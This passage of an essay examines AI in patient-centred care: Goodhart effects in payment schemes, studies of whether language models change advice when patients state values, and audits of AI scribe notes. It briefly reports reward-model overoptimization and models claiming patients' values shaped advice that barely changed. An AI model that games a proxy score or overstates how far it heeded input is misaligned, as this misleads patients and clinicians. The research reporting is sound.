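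Another safeguard is to limit how hard anyone pushes. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured this in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). Human ratings were too expensive to collect at every step, so they let one large model play the part of the true judge and trained smaller models to imitate its ratings. They then selected or trained text to please the imitators. When they picked the best of many drafts, the true score followed

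$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

where $d$ measures how far the selection had moved from the original model's ordinary output, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the imitator. The true score rose until $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and then fell, although the imitator's own score kept climbing. ACCORD looks similar in outline, since moderate sugar control had helped newly diagnosed patients in the British trial. But the two trials enrolled different kinds of patient, so they don't trace a single curve.

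CMS limits the pressure by asking for a modest improvement, paying nothing extra above the threshold, and monitoring for overtreatment, for which it can expel an organisation. It also excludes people in palliative care and frail patients over 80, for whom targeting a blood test result makes least sense. These precautions are sensible, but nobody can tell from the proxy alone when pursuing it further starts to make the true outcome worse. Gao and colleagues could find that point because they also had the true judge's score.

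The limits depend on an independent check, so audits are the most important of the three safeguards. In ACCESS, patients' overall impression of change could serve as that check. If an organisation's depression scores fell sharply while most of its patients said they felt no different, there would be a problem with one of the two measures. The check would be better if CMS collected the answers itself. It is also tempting to turn a good check into another target. CMS plans to consider paying for results on the disability questionnaire from the second year, and it would then need a new measure to audit those results.

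Yu and colleagues recommend retraining medical AI regularly and monitoring its output, because the data it learned from go out of date. Retraining does not fix a measure that no longer reflects patients' well-being, because a model retrained on coached answers would learn what coached patients say. Monitoring helps only if it includes a measure that the software was not optimised to improve and its owners had no reason to influence.

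### A trial with the accounts held back

ACCESS could partly answer this question because CMS will assign people at random. In the first year, about one in ten applicants to a track will go into a control group and receive only the usual Medicare services for twelve months. The evaluators will use claims and surveys to compare costs, use of services and health. But the control group never gives the organisations a starting score, so the evaluators would have to ask both groups the same survey questions. Even then, a good result would show that the extra care was worth having, but not whether paying for the score had distorted it.

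Isolating the distortion would require a trial with three groups. In the first, software would adjust patients' treatment to improve their scores on a PROM, and the company supplying it would be paid according to those scores. The second group would use the same software, but the company would receive a flat fee. The third would receive usual care. At the start, interviewers independent of the company would ask each patient what they most wanted to change in their life, and a year later they would ask whether it had changed. The company would never see these accounts, and the software would not be trained on them. Because people's standards shift, the interviewers would also ask patients whether they still wanted the same things.

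Suppose that half of the patients in the flat-fee group said that what mattered to them had improved. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall to 45% under results-based payment, a trial would need about 1,560 patients in each group, and more if it randomised whole clinics. That would be a large trial, but it would involve few patients by Medicare's standards.

If the paid-for score and patients' accounts both improved more under results-based payment than under a flat fee, fears about Goodhart's law would look exaggerated for this measure at this level of pressure. If the score improved more but the accounts stayed the same or got worse, the payment would have improved questionnaire answers without improving patients' lives. If the score rose but the accounts did not improve even under a flat fee, the questionnaire was a poor proxy to begin with, and removing the financial incentive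 would not fix it.

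## Whether AI advice changes when patients say what matters

Patients' accounts are a good check on software's results when the software doesn't use them as input. But on the second position, software should also respond to what patients say. This is easy to test with large language models, because a researcher can add a sentence about the patient's values to a case and see whether the advice changes.

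Similarly, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4 advise on growth hormone for the 14-year-old boy as his doctor, his insurer and his parents. Its assessment of the risks and benefits differed with each role. The researchers contrast him with an eight-year-old who has very little growth hormone and a mutation in the gene for it. Treating the younger boy is uncontroversial, so the advice about him shouldn't depend on who is asking.

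If nobody specifies a point of view, the model's answer partly reflects how its developers trained it. They first train it on a huge collection of text. They then hire people to write good answers to sample questions and rank the model's own answers, and train it further to produce answers that such people would rank highly. For InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, about 40 contractors did this work. OpenAI screened them for sensitivity to the preferences of different groups, but they weren't choosing answers for any particular patient.

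The growth-hormone example shows that the advice can change, but it doesn't test whether a patient's own words can change it. A model told to speak for the parents can rely on what parents typically want, but a patient with unusual priorities needs the model to respond to what she said.

### Labels for hidden values

Doctors could at least find out which way a system leans before they use it. "The Missing Dimension in Clinical AI", a paper published in *NEJM AI* in 2026, proposed labels called "Values In the Model", similar to the nutrition labels on food. Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School led the paper as part of a project on responsible AI in health care, according to the University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?*

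In the paper's hypothetical example, a 60-year-old man has lower back pain. At a hospital that earns a fee for each scan, the software recommends an MRI to rule out rare but serious causes. An insurer's software recommends physiotherapy and waiting. Doctors could defend either recommendation on medical grounds, so a patient who saw only one would have no reason to suspect that money had influenced it.

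To fill in the labels, researchers would build a large library of short case descriptions in which values conflict. Patients, clinicians, insurers and others would say what they would do in each case, and researchers would compare a system's answers with each group's. A label might show that a system tends to favour aggressive treatment, or that it agrees with insurers more often than with patients. Developers would also have to disclose whether they had deliberately trained the system towards a particular viewpoint.

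These vignettes can't have a single correct answer. In one, a young woman hospitalised with heart complications from anorexia refuses food supplements, and her doctors must decide whether to feed her through a tube against her will. Among clinicians, 47% put more weight on her autonomy and 53% on preventing imminent harm, and fourteen language models were also divided.

One of McDougall's complaints about Watson for Oncology is that nothing on the screen marked its ranking as a value judgement. A label would fix that, but it wouldn't make the ranking respond to the patient. A woman who learns that her hospital's software favours aggressive treatment knows to be wary of it, but not what it would have recommended if it had considered her wishes. Even a system that usually agrees with patients may be wrong for her.

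### Two cases and thirteen endings

The proposal also lacked data on how real systems respond to patients' values. Sanjay Basu, a doctor at the health company Waymark and the University of California, San Francisco, ran a small experiment to provide some (*The Value Sensitivity Gap*, 2026). The experiment used two vignettes, one about a cancer patient on chemotherapy who had no primary care doctor and the other about a patient with chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder.

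He gave each vignette 13 endings. One stated no preferences, and the other 12 were pairs of opposite statements on six topics: quality or length of life, risk, cost, natural or conventional treatment, how demanding a treatment could be, and how much the patient wanted to decide for themselves. For example, one patient said that quality of life mattered more than length, and another wanted to live as long as possible even with severe side effects. Within each vignette, the patients differed only in what they wanted, a comparison missing from the simulations of Zhong and Wang's method.

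Basu gave every version to four language models, for a total of 104 trials (2 × 13 × 4). Basu instructed each model to act as a doctor's assistant and take account of any stated preferences. Each model had to recommend a treatment and rate how aggressive it was from 1 to 5. It also had to answer "true" or "false" to two questions: whether it had acknowledged the patient's values, and whether those values had influenced its advice.

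Basu's main measure, the value sensitivity index, is

$$\frac{|A_{\text{stated}}-A_{\text{none}}|}{4}$$

where $A_{\text{stated}}$ is the aggressiveness rating when the patient states a preference and $A_{\text{none}}$ is the rating when the patient states none. The largest possible change on a five-point scale is 4, so the index runs from 0 to 1. For eight of the 12 statements, Basu also predicted whether the advice should become more or less aggressive.

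| Model | Rating with no stated preference | Average index | Changes in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.16 | 75% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.18 | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.13 | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 0.27 | 100% |

All four models marked the patient's values as acknowledged in every trial that stated any. Three also marked the values as having influenced the advice in all of these trials, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 95%. Yet the ratings moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points. The paper's index for this shift is 13% to 27%, but its text also gives the shift as 3% to 7% of the maximum. The lower figures look like the index divided by four a second time, so the index is the better figure to use.

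Basu warns that a model's response can reassure a doctor that the patient's values were considered when the recommendation has barely changed. The danger is real, because a doctor who reads "given this patient's wish to avoid side effects" will naturally assume that the wish made a difference. But the models' perfect score for acknowledging preferences isn't surprising, since the instructions told them to consider preferences and gave them a box to tick.

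### How much should the advice change?

Basu's index compares a patient who states a preference with one who states none. A comparison between two patients who want opposite things gives a different impression. Calculated from Basu's regression, the average changes across the four models were:

| Topic | Statement favouring more treatment | Statement favouring less | Gap between the two patients |
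|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Willing to take higher risks: +1.32 | Wants the safest option: −1.13 | 2.45 |
| Length or quality of life | Wants to live as long as possible: +1.36 | Quality matters more: −0.88 | 2.24 |
| Kind of treatment | Prefers conventional medicine: +0.25 | Wants natural approaches first: −1.00 | 1.25 |
| Cost | Not a concern: +0.50 | Prefers cheaper options: −0.25 | 0.75 |

The ratings for a bold patient and a cautious one differed by 2.45 points, more than half of the possible range. These models responded a good deal to attitudes to risk and to length of life, and much less to cost.

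The failures were also milder than they look from the percentages. The four models each responded to eight statements, and in seven of the 32 cases the rating didn't change in the expected direction. In six of those seven, it didn't change at all. Four of those six involved patients asking Claude or Gemini for gentler or cheaper care when both models already rated their advice at 2. Those ratings had little room to fall, and leaving the advice unchanged may have been right.

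Nobody knows how large the changes should have been. Chest discomfort may be a sign of a heart attack, so a good doctor would recommend tests even to a patient who prefers natural remedies. Defenders of the fourth position would worry if a single sentence could stop a model from recommending those tests. But the student with epilepsy is choosing between reasonable drugs, so his preference should be able to reverse the recommendation. An average across both kinds of decision can't show whether a model changes its advice in the right cases.

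An aggressiveness rating also measures a change of treatment only indirectly. A model could recommend a different drug with the same rating, or the same drug with a higher one. The models rated their own advice, and Basu didn't check the ratings against clinicians' judgements.

The experiment was small, as Basu acknowledges. A program searched 98,759 notes by community health workers, pharmacists and care coordinators, flagged 69 as involving patients' preferences and turned them into 22 vignettes. Basu used two of these and ran each combination once. Newer models have since replaced the ones he tested, so the ranking is little help to a hospital choosing software today. He plans a larger study with 20 to 30 vignettes, repeated runs and a panel of clinicians who won't know which answers they are judging. Until someone runs such a study on current models, his results are better evidence that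 the problem can occur than of how common it is.

### Changing the instructions

Basu also tested whether any of six changes to the instructions would make GPT-5.2 more responsive. He used only the patient with chest discomfort and tried each change with the same 13 endings, for another 78 trials. Under the original instructions, the rating moved in the expected direction for four of the eight statements, with an average index of 0.17.

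| Remedy | Average index | Expected direction |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 0.17 | 4 of 8 |
| List the patient's values first | 0.15 | 4 of 8 |
| Score each treatment on several criteria | 0.23 | 5 of 8 |
| Describe the advice for a patient with opposite values | 0.23 | 4 of 8 |
| Study examples of how values should change advice | 0.23 | 4 of 8 |
| Have a second prompt review the advice for ethics | 0.17 | 4 of 8 |
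| Report its own default leanings first | 0.23 | 5 of 8 |

The two best remedies each gained one statement out of eight. The ethics review couldn't have helped, because Basu recorded its comments but didn't use them to revise the advice. More surprisingly, the examples failed to improve the direction in which the advice changed, even though one included an explicit instruction to give less aggressive care to a patient who puts quality of life first.

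None of the gains was statistically significant, but none could have been with so few changed ratings. The test compares paired ratings and ignores pairs that don't change, and each remedy changed at most five ratings. Even if all five had moved the same way, the smallest possible $p$-value would have been $2/2^5=0.0625$, far above the 0.0083 threshold Basu used to account for six comparisons. He concluded that new instructions alone are unlikely to solve the problem and that developers may need to change how they train the models, and he may be right, but this experiment was too small to show it.

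### A decision aid for knee surgery

Vignettes can't show whether patients get care that suits them better. A trial in Texas by Prakash Jayakumar, Kevin Bozic and colleagues, published in *JAMA Network Open* in 2021, came closer. They enrolled 129 people with knee osteoarthritis who were considering a knee replacement. Sixty-nine used a decision aid that combined educational material, questions about their preferences, and an AI estimate of their likely results from surgery. The other 60 received only educational material and the usual care. All then discussed the choice with a surgeon.

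Patients who used the aid scored 20 percentage points higher on a test of decision quality (95% confidence interval 14 to 26). They were also less likely to rate the surgeon low on involving them in the decision (12%, compared with 47%). Appointments were not significantly longer. A few months later, the aid group scored 4.9 points better on a questionnaire about knee function.

These are good results for patients' experience of making a decision, but the evidence on the decision itself is weaker. Treatment matched the patient's preference for 84% of the aid group and 73% of the others, and 23% of the aid group had a knee replacement, compared with 12% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant. A trial would need about 215 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 73% to 84%, so this one could easily have missed it. The improvement in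 knee function may have come partly from the extra operations.

The trial also doesn't show which part of the aid helped. Patients may have benefited from seeing a personal forecast, from thinking about their preferences before the appointment, or from both. The patient and surgeon ranked treatments by the patient's values, so the AI didn't have to, which is how the second position would divide the work.

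In an Australian trial of 211 people with knee osteoarthritis (Zhou and colleagues, 2024), seeing a prediction of how much they would benefit from a knee replacement did not change participants' willingness to have one when they were asked six months later. This suggests that a forecast alone may have little effect, and that the questions about preferences or the talk with the surgeon contributed to the results in Texas. A forecast might confirm what a patient already wanted, so unchanged willingness isn't necessarily a failure.

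Researchers have published many ways to include patients' preferences in medical decision models, but few tests of whether patients are better off as a result. Abbasgholizadeh Rahimi and colleagues (2022) searched for studies that applied AI to shared decision-making and found only six. A 2025 review by Fusiak and colleagues, which Basu cites, covers 45 publications on including preferences in these models.

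### Using a prediction of death to start a conversation

Software can also help a patient's account influence care without processing the account. Christopher Manz, Ravi Parikh and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania used an algorithm that estimates a cancer patient's risk of dying within six months. They used it to remind clinicians to hold serious-illness conversations, not to choose treatments. In these conversations, a clinician asks what the patient understands about the illness, what they fear and what they want from the time they have left.

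Each week clinicians received an email that compared their number of conversations with their colleagues' and listed patients whose risk was at least 10% and who had appointments in the coming week. They also received a text message on the day of the appointment, unless they had opted out for that patient. Groups of clinicians started receiving these prompts at different times, in random order, so that the researchers could compare appointments before and after the prompts began.

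The first results, published in *JAMA Oncology* in 2020, covered 78 clinicians and 14,607 patients. For high-risk patients, clinicians recorded a conversation at 3.6% of appointments without the prompts and 15.2% with them. The rate roughly quadrupled, but about 85% of these appointments still had no recorded conversation. The prompts combined an algorithm with emails and comparisons between colleagues, so the trial doesn't isolate the algorithm's effect.

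A longer follow-up, published in 2023, looked at patients who died. In their last days, 7.5% of those in the prompted period received chemotherapy or similar drugs, compared with 10.4% before. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.25 (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.57), a much larger effect than the unadjusted ratio of about 0.7, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The prompts did not change the use of hospices or intensive care, or how many patients died in hospital.

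Less chemotherapy near death is usually good, because it rarely helps by then and often makes people ill. But the researchers counted treatments and did not compare them with what each patient had asked for. Some of the patients who stopped might have wanted to keep trying every drug. To show that the conversations helped patients get what they wanted, a study would have to record each patient's wishes and the care they then received.

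Takvorian and colleagues (2024) added prompts for patients in a later Pennsylvania trial with 4,450 people. Some patients were asked about their priorities before an appointment, some had clinicians who received reminders, and some had both. Within six months, clinicians had recorded a conversation with 14.1% of patients in the combined group, compared with 11.2% in the control group. Prompting only one side made almost no difference. The gain from combining them was of borderline statistical significance, but it makes sense that a conversation is more likely when both people have prepared for it.

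In these trials, software optimised for a measurable outcome helped preserve patients' accounts. An algorithm that predicts only death can still identify which patients should be asked soon what they want, without interpreting their answers. This avoids Basu's problem of advice that barely changes, but it works only if the clinician listens and acts.

### What patients want from AI

Most patients seem to want this kind of human involvement. *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) describes a survey of 5,330 American adults, released in November 2026 by the West Health-Gallup Center on Healthcare in America. In that survey, 56% would be comfortable with AI making decisions about diagnosis or treatment if their doctor could overrule it, but only 9% would want it to make medical decisions without a doctor's review. In a separate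 survey of 1,007 clinicians, 36% thought most of their patients would be comfortable with AI decisions that a doctor could overrule.

| Task in the Gallup survey | AI decides, doctor can overrule | Doctor decides with help from AI | AI decides alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing medical images | 53% | 52% | 13% |
| Choosing medication | 49% | 45% | 11% |

About the same share of people were comfortable whether the doctor or the AI made the first decision, as long as a doctor made the final one.

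Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026, seems to point the other way. It found that 60% were uncomfortable with AI in their own care for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, and 30% were comfortable. The wording probably explains much of the difference, because Pew didn't say in this question that a doctor could step in. When Pew asked separately about making a diagnosis, 47% were open to AI doing it with a final human review, 3% were open to AI doing it alone and 41% opposed both.

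In the same survey, 55% of upper-income adults thought AI would lead to better health for patients, compared with 25% of lower-income adults. Basu, whose vignettes came from the care of low-income patients on Medicaid, worries that such patients have little power to challenge a recommendation that doesn't suit them. If so, the people who doubt AI most may also find it hardest to refuse its advice.

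Neither survey asked whether people would want AI to know their priorities. A doctor's right to overrule the software protects a patient's values only if the doctor knows those values. Among clinicians in the Gallup survey, 89% had used AI for work in the past year, but only 20% had received formal training in it. Patients may not know there is anything to correct, since Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026) reports that people are uncertain whether their care involves AI.

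### "What matters most to you?"

In the Los Angeles Times in 2026, the doctors James Weinstein and Ogan Gurel argued for keeping a human involved because the best choice for many common conditions depends on what matters most to the patient, a question they said AI cannot address. Weinstein is also global head of Health Futures at Microsoft, which develops AI systems. His job gives him inside knowledge of the technology, but his employer benefits if people see AI as a safe assistant to doctors.

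Weinstein and Gurel describe a retired teacher who arrived frightened after an AI symptom checker found an abnormal heart rhythm and favoured an invasive procedure. They learned from the patient that avoiding a long recovery and being able to travel to see the grandchildren mattered most. Medication and monitoring suited these goals better and had good evidence behind them. The two doctors write that the AI wasn't wrong but didn't take into account what mattered to the patient.

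That is a convincing criticism of the symptom checker, but it doesn't prove that AI can't do better. A doctor who never asked about the grandchildren wouldn't have known about them either. If the software had asked what the patient most wanted to avoid, it might have suggested medication. Basu's results count against the broad version of the claim, since all four models changed their advice when given a clear statement of values, mostly in the expected direction. But they also support a narrower warning that telling a model what matters doesn't guarantee its advice will change enough.

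Weinstein and Gurel are more convincing when they say that AI can't determine what a probability means to a particular person. A doctor can't determine this alone either, so both have to learn it from the patient.

They also tell of a friend who called for advice about an MRI after two doctors and an AI tool had given conflicting opinions. When they asked what mattered most, there was a long pause. Basu's imaginary patients each stated one clear preference in a single sentence, whereas many real patients have several that conflict, or haven't yet worked out what they want. His experiment therefore tested how AI responds to a clear preference, which is easier than working out what a patient wants. The Texas trial and the Pennsylvania trials included that harder step, but people did it rather than AI.

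Language models can ask questions too, and a patient might find it easier to admit a fear to a machine than to a busy surgeon. But the model may not summarise the answer faithfully. Weinstein and Gurel claim that AI has the least information about the conversation between doctor and patient. That is probably true of most tools today, but it could quickly become less true if patients let software record their appointments.

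### A trial of advice with and without the patient's account

To find out whether a patient's account improves AI advice, researchers would need patients who face a real choice between reasonable treatments, such as knee surgery or physiotherapy. Before anyone sees a recommendation, an independent interviewer would ask each patient what they want to protect, what they want to avoid and how they feel about risk. The patient would then check and correct the written account.

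Researchers could run the software twice for each patient, once with the patient's own account and once with the account of another patient who wanted something different. Clinicians who didn't know which account had produced each recommendation would read the patient's real account and pick the recommendation that suited it better. If the software ignored the accounts, they would pick correctly about half the time. With about 200 patients, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 60% correct picks. Nobody would receive the advice based on someone else's account, so this part of the trial would be safe and cheap.

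The test should also include some cases where the patient's values should not change the advice, such as a patient with clear signs of a heart attack who has not refused treatment. A system that changed its advice in those cases would be too easily swayed, even if it did well on the knee cases.

The clinical part would randomly assign patients to three groups. In one, the doctor would receive AI advice based on the chart alone. In another, the AI would also receive the patient's account. In the last, the doctor would receive the account but no AI advice. A panel of patients and clinicians, who wouldn't know which group each patient was in, would judge whether the treatment fitted what the patient had said mattered. Because values can change in conversation, interviewers would ask about them again after the appointment. A year later, they would ask whether the patient regretted the choice.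 The trial would need about 1,090 patients in each group to detect a rise in good matches from 75% to 80%.

If patients got better-matched treatment when the AI had their accounts than when it had only their charts, the second position would have the evidence it now lacks. If the advice changed but the treatments fit no better, hospitals would need to look at how doctors used the advice. If doctors who read the accounts chose equally well-matched treatments without AI, a hospital could get the same benefit by paying for the interviews.

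## Whether language models can record a patient's story faithfully

Advice can reflect a patient's priorities only if the record of those priorities is accurate, and software increasingly writes that record. When Kleinman complained in 1988 that symptom scales miss suffering, a computer could do little with a patient's words except store them or turn them into numbers. Large language models can take in a patient's whole story as free text, so it is no longer true that machines can use only numbers. The reasons for doubting that a score can capture a story still apply, however, to any score the software produces.

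A patient's story usually changes several times as it passes through a health system. A program transcribes the speech, and a language model condenses the transcript into a note. Other software may turn the note into a diagnostic code or a score and use it to recommend treatment. Suppose a man with heart failure tells his doctor, "I can put up with the breathlessness, but the grandchildren don't stay any more." The transcript may contain every word, but the note may read "tolerating breathlessness on exertion". The code will record heart failure, and the software may recommend leaving his treatment unchanged. The record is accurate, but someone who reads only the note won't learn that his grandchildren have stopped staying with him.

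### From speech to transcript

AI scribes, also called ambient scribes, record a consultation and draft a note for the clinician to check. Ursin and Salloch argue in *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* that these scribes do more than transcribe, because they select and rearrange what people say and so influence what later readers believe about the patient.

Mistakes can begin with the transcript. Allison Koenecke and colleagues (2020) found that five commercial speech-recognition systems got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. In 2024 Koenecke and others found that OpenAI's widely used Whisper system had inserted whole phrases that no one had said in about 1% of recordings, slightly more often when the speaker had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Newer systems probably make fewer mistakes, but the patients most at risk are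 those who already have trouble getting others to listen to them. Ursin and Salloch regard such errors as a technological form of testimonial injustice.

Even a perfect transcript leaves out how someone spoke. Patients in a Dutch study of scribes said the software might miss sarcasm or a facial expression. A patient who says "I'm managing fine" while in tears can mean the opposite.

### What the notes leave out or change

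*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) compared consultation transcripts with the notes that three commercial scribes produced. The researchers ran 142 consultations through the products: 57 recorded British GP consultations with actors as patients, 45 American clinic visits and 40 scenarios they had written. They used an AI model to search the resulting 565 notes for possible errors. They then used two models from different companies to try to refute each of the 5,898 candidates that seemed important, with a third to break ties, and 618 remained.

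By this count, 31.3% of the notes had at least one error (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). Some errors, such as invented names and dates, would be less likely in a hospital whose scribe had access to the patient's record, and without these the figure was 24.8%. Two of the products described physical examinations in notes on telephone calls. In another case, a doctor mentioned a treatment and then explicitly took it back, but the notes recorded it as given. One of the researchers, a physician, checked 21 of the errors and agreed with 20, and an outside clinician checked 12 and agreed with all of them.

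Omissions matter most for the patient's account, and their share of errors varies widely between audits. They made up between 54% and 86% of all errors in four earlier audits, compared with 23.1% in this one. Fox and colleagues suspected that much of the difference came from how strictly the reviewers judged, so they gave one AI reviewer the same evidence under strict and lenient instructions. It confirmed 9.3% of the candidate errors under the strict instructions and 79.0% under the lenient ones. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error, depending on the standard.

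The strict standard allowed reviewers to dismiss an omission as immaterial or as normal practice in clinical notes. A reviewer could reasonably have dismissed leaving out the grandchildren on either ground, but the grandfather might call them the most important thing he mentioned. No real patients took part, so the error rate reflects what clinicians and AI models think a note should contain.

Another AI system could check the notes. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which an AI checker with access to the patient's record agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in hospital summaries. But a checker that goes through a note statement by statement can easily miss omissions, which is the main claim of a companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). In a sample consultation from that paper, the doctor tells a man to continue his blood-pressure medication. The note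 omits the instruction, yet the sample verdict is that the note has no errors, because every statement in it matches something in the transcript.

Doctors are supposed to catch such omissions when they review the draft. Van Linschoten, van Loon and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient scribe in general practice*, observed 535 consultations with 12 Dutch GPs, before and after the GPs started using a scribe. With the scribe, the treatment plans in the notes were 57% longer and the section for what the patient reports was 15% longer, but the notes mentioned 20% fewer symptoms (95% confidence interval 8% to 31% fewer). The GPs said they corrected nearly every draft, so some symptoms seem to have disappeared despite their review. A before-and-after study can't rule out other causes, although the result was similar when the researchers adjusted for the type of complaint.

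Doctors leave things out too, so it matters what AI notes are compared with. Ashok Reddy and colleagues at the Veterans Health Administration recorded five simulated visits and had 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians write notes from them, according to UW Medicine (2026). Raters who didn't know who had written each note scored the AI notes lower in all ten areas of quality, with thoroughness among the largest gaps, epocrates reports. An Australian evaluation, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, compared 18 pairs of notes from real appointments, and the AI notes scored higher, with 37.1 out of 40 against 34.6 for the clinicians' notes. The AI notes were more thorough but slightly less accurate.

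The results may differ because the scribes were compared with different kinds of notes. Reddy's clinicians wrote from a recording as part of a study, while the Australian clinicians had written their notes during ordinary working days. A scribe may well record more than a hurried doctor but less than an attentive one. The scores are also questionable. Fox and colleagues cite a study of emergency-department notes in which two ratings of the same note, on the scale that both comparisons adapted, hardly agreed (a correlation of 0.07).

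Changes of wording are harder to count than omissions. In *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, a clinician describes asking whether a patient could hear any voices. The scribe wrote that the patient "denied auditory hallucinations". The clinician was pleased with this wording, which is shorter and more useful to colleagues. But "denied" slightly suggests doubt about the patient's answer, and the technical term suggests a more precise question than the one the patient answered. A widow who sometimes hears her husband say goodnight might say no to a question about "voices" because she doesn't think of her husband as a voice. The note would make it harder for the next psychiatrist to discover that she hears him.

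### Whether doctors pay more attention

An AI scribe might help a patient be heard even if its notes are imperfect, because a doctor who isn't typing can listen. The main randomised trials mostly measured effects on doctors. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Lukac and colleagues assigned 238 physicians in Los Angeles to one of two scribes or to usual practice. One product, Nabla, cut note-writing time by 9.5% compared with usual practice, and the other, Microsoft's DAX Copilot, made no clear difference. Scores for burnout and workload seemed to improve with both. The doctors used the scribes in only about a third of visits and reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally". A second trial found less exhaustion and about 22 minutes less documentation a day, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate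 Pragmatic Trial*.

*Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* provides better evidence on attention, because observers in the room timed eye contact during 169 consultations with nine clinicians in Singapore. Clinicians made eye contact 69.6% of the time without a scribe and 77.1% of the time with one. The gain is worthwhile, but clinicians who knew that someone was timing their eye contact may have tried harder.

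In the Dutch study, patients' ratings of communication did not change. Most of the GPs said they had hardly typed during consultations anyway, so a scribe could free up little of their attention. Still, some of the 48 patients interviewed felt that their doctor listened more. Most patients and GPs thought a scribe could make it harder for people to talk about subjects such as addiction or domestic violence, although most patients said they had not felt inhibited themselves.

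One Dutch GP noticed that the summaries got worse when the conversation wandered, and became less inclined to make small talk. Ursin and Salloch worry more about this change in the conversation than about small talk missing from the note, since doctors have always left it out. If people start saying only what the software can use, parts of the patient's story will go unsaid. The grandfather might have mentioned his grandchildren only because his doctor asked about his weekend.

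### Turning a patient's words into a score

Hospitals that want comparable results can use a language model to score what patients write in their own words. Oscar Kjell and colleagues (2022) asked 608 people to describe their well-being freely and trained a model to predict their questionnaire scores from the text. The predicted and actual scores had a correlation of 0.85, which is about as high as the usual reliability of a questionnaire.

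This result shows only that the text contains what the questionnaire measures. Training a model to predict questionnaire scores does not reward it for using anything else a person wrote. If someone's description suggests a much better life than her score does, training counts the difference as an error, even if the description is right.

Bond, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Align With Person‐Centred Principles in Mental Health Nursing?*, summarise a study in which Garcia and colleagues asked whether answers to open questions could add something to questionnaires. The 44 participants were Swedish adolescents who had eight weeks of internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy. They completed rating scales and answered open questions, and AI converted the open answers into numbers. Bond and colleagues take the study as a sign that such answers can complement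 rating scales by bringing patients' stories into the measurement of results. With so few participants, the study justifies trying the method in larger trials but not yet relying on it.

The same review describes a model by Alves and colleagues that estimates scores on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire from clinicians' notes, using records of more than 3.5 million American patients. This model can fill gaps when nobody has given the patient the questionnaire. But it scores what a clinician wrote about the patient, so anything the clinician left out can't affect the result. Bond and colleagues write that such estimates should not replace what patients say.

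Lázaro and Moscardó (2024), in *Qualitative Health-Related Quality of Life and Natural Language Processing*, found few studies that used language processing to assess quality of life, and they propose a method of their own. Software would transcribe an interview, summarise it, pick out keywords and assign the patient to categories that psychologists had chosen. To find the keywords, the program represents each phrase, and the whole text, as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. It then picks the phrases with the highest cosine similarity to the whole:

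$$\cos(p,d)=\frac{p\cdot d}{\lVert p\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

where $p$ stands for the phrase and $d$ for the document. The result is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common.

Suppose the grandfather says nine sentences about his breathing and one about his grandchildren. In a simplified two-dimensional version, each sentence about breathing is $(1,0)$, the one about his grandchildren is $(0,1)$, and the document is the sum of all ten, $(9,1)$. Each sentence about breathing scores $9/\sqrt{82}$, or 0.99, and the one about his grandchildren scores $1/\sqrt{82}$, or 0.11. The method selects sentences that are typical of the interview, but people often mention what matters most to them only once, perhaps as they are leaving.

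Lázaro and Moscardó allow for new categories when patients raise new topics, and they want experts to check the software's labels. A patient could easily check them too, since only she knows whether "family" or "fear of dying" better describes what she said.

### Replies that sound caring

Language models also reply to patients, and their replies can show whether they have understood the patient's story. *Unlikely Storyteller* (2026) compares doctors' original replies in 1,000 consultations from a Chinese medical website with two replies to each from OpenAI's o3-mini. The model wrote one reply without special instructions and the other with a short prompt asking for storytelling, empathy, personal detail and clear explanations. An AI program and a human expert counted how often each reply had these features.

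The prompted replies did best overall. They offered more emotional support, explained more medical terms, considered the patient's preferences more often and linked symptoms to feelings much more often. The doctors rarely did these things, which the researchers attribute mainly to lack of time.

No patient judged the replies, so we don't know whether people felt understood or only received more sympathetic sentences. The experiment also examined the stories the model told patients, rather than whether it preserved the stories patients told. Software had summarised each patient's question before the model answered it. Under this scheme, a reply that links chest tightness to worry about work counts as empathic, even if it misrepresents a patient who is worried about his marriage.

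A Dartmouth study suggests that a warm tone can hide a failure to ask patients enough. NEPM's *Dartmouth study finds AI can help doctors sound more empathetic* reports that Sarah Preum, Tim Burdick and colleagues trained six language models on more than 146,000 online conversations between patients and clinicians. The models then drafted replies for doctors to review. The drafts often sounded more compassionate than the clinicians' own messages, but they skipped important follow-up questions, such as when a pain had started. The models tended to go straight to a diagnosis or a drug, while the clinicians were more cautious.

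When recording a patient's story, failing to ask questions is a worse fault than a blunt tone would be. McClimans's distinction between a genuine question and an exam question applies here, because a reply that begins with a diagnosis gives the patient little chance to show that the doctor has misunderstood the problem. Preum told NEPM that teaching a model to ask good follow-up questions is difficult, and she has built a system that asks more of them and diagnoses less. If it works, that would be evidence against the view that the technology itself is at fault.

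### Predicting what a silent patient would want

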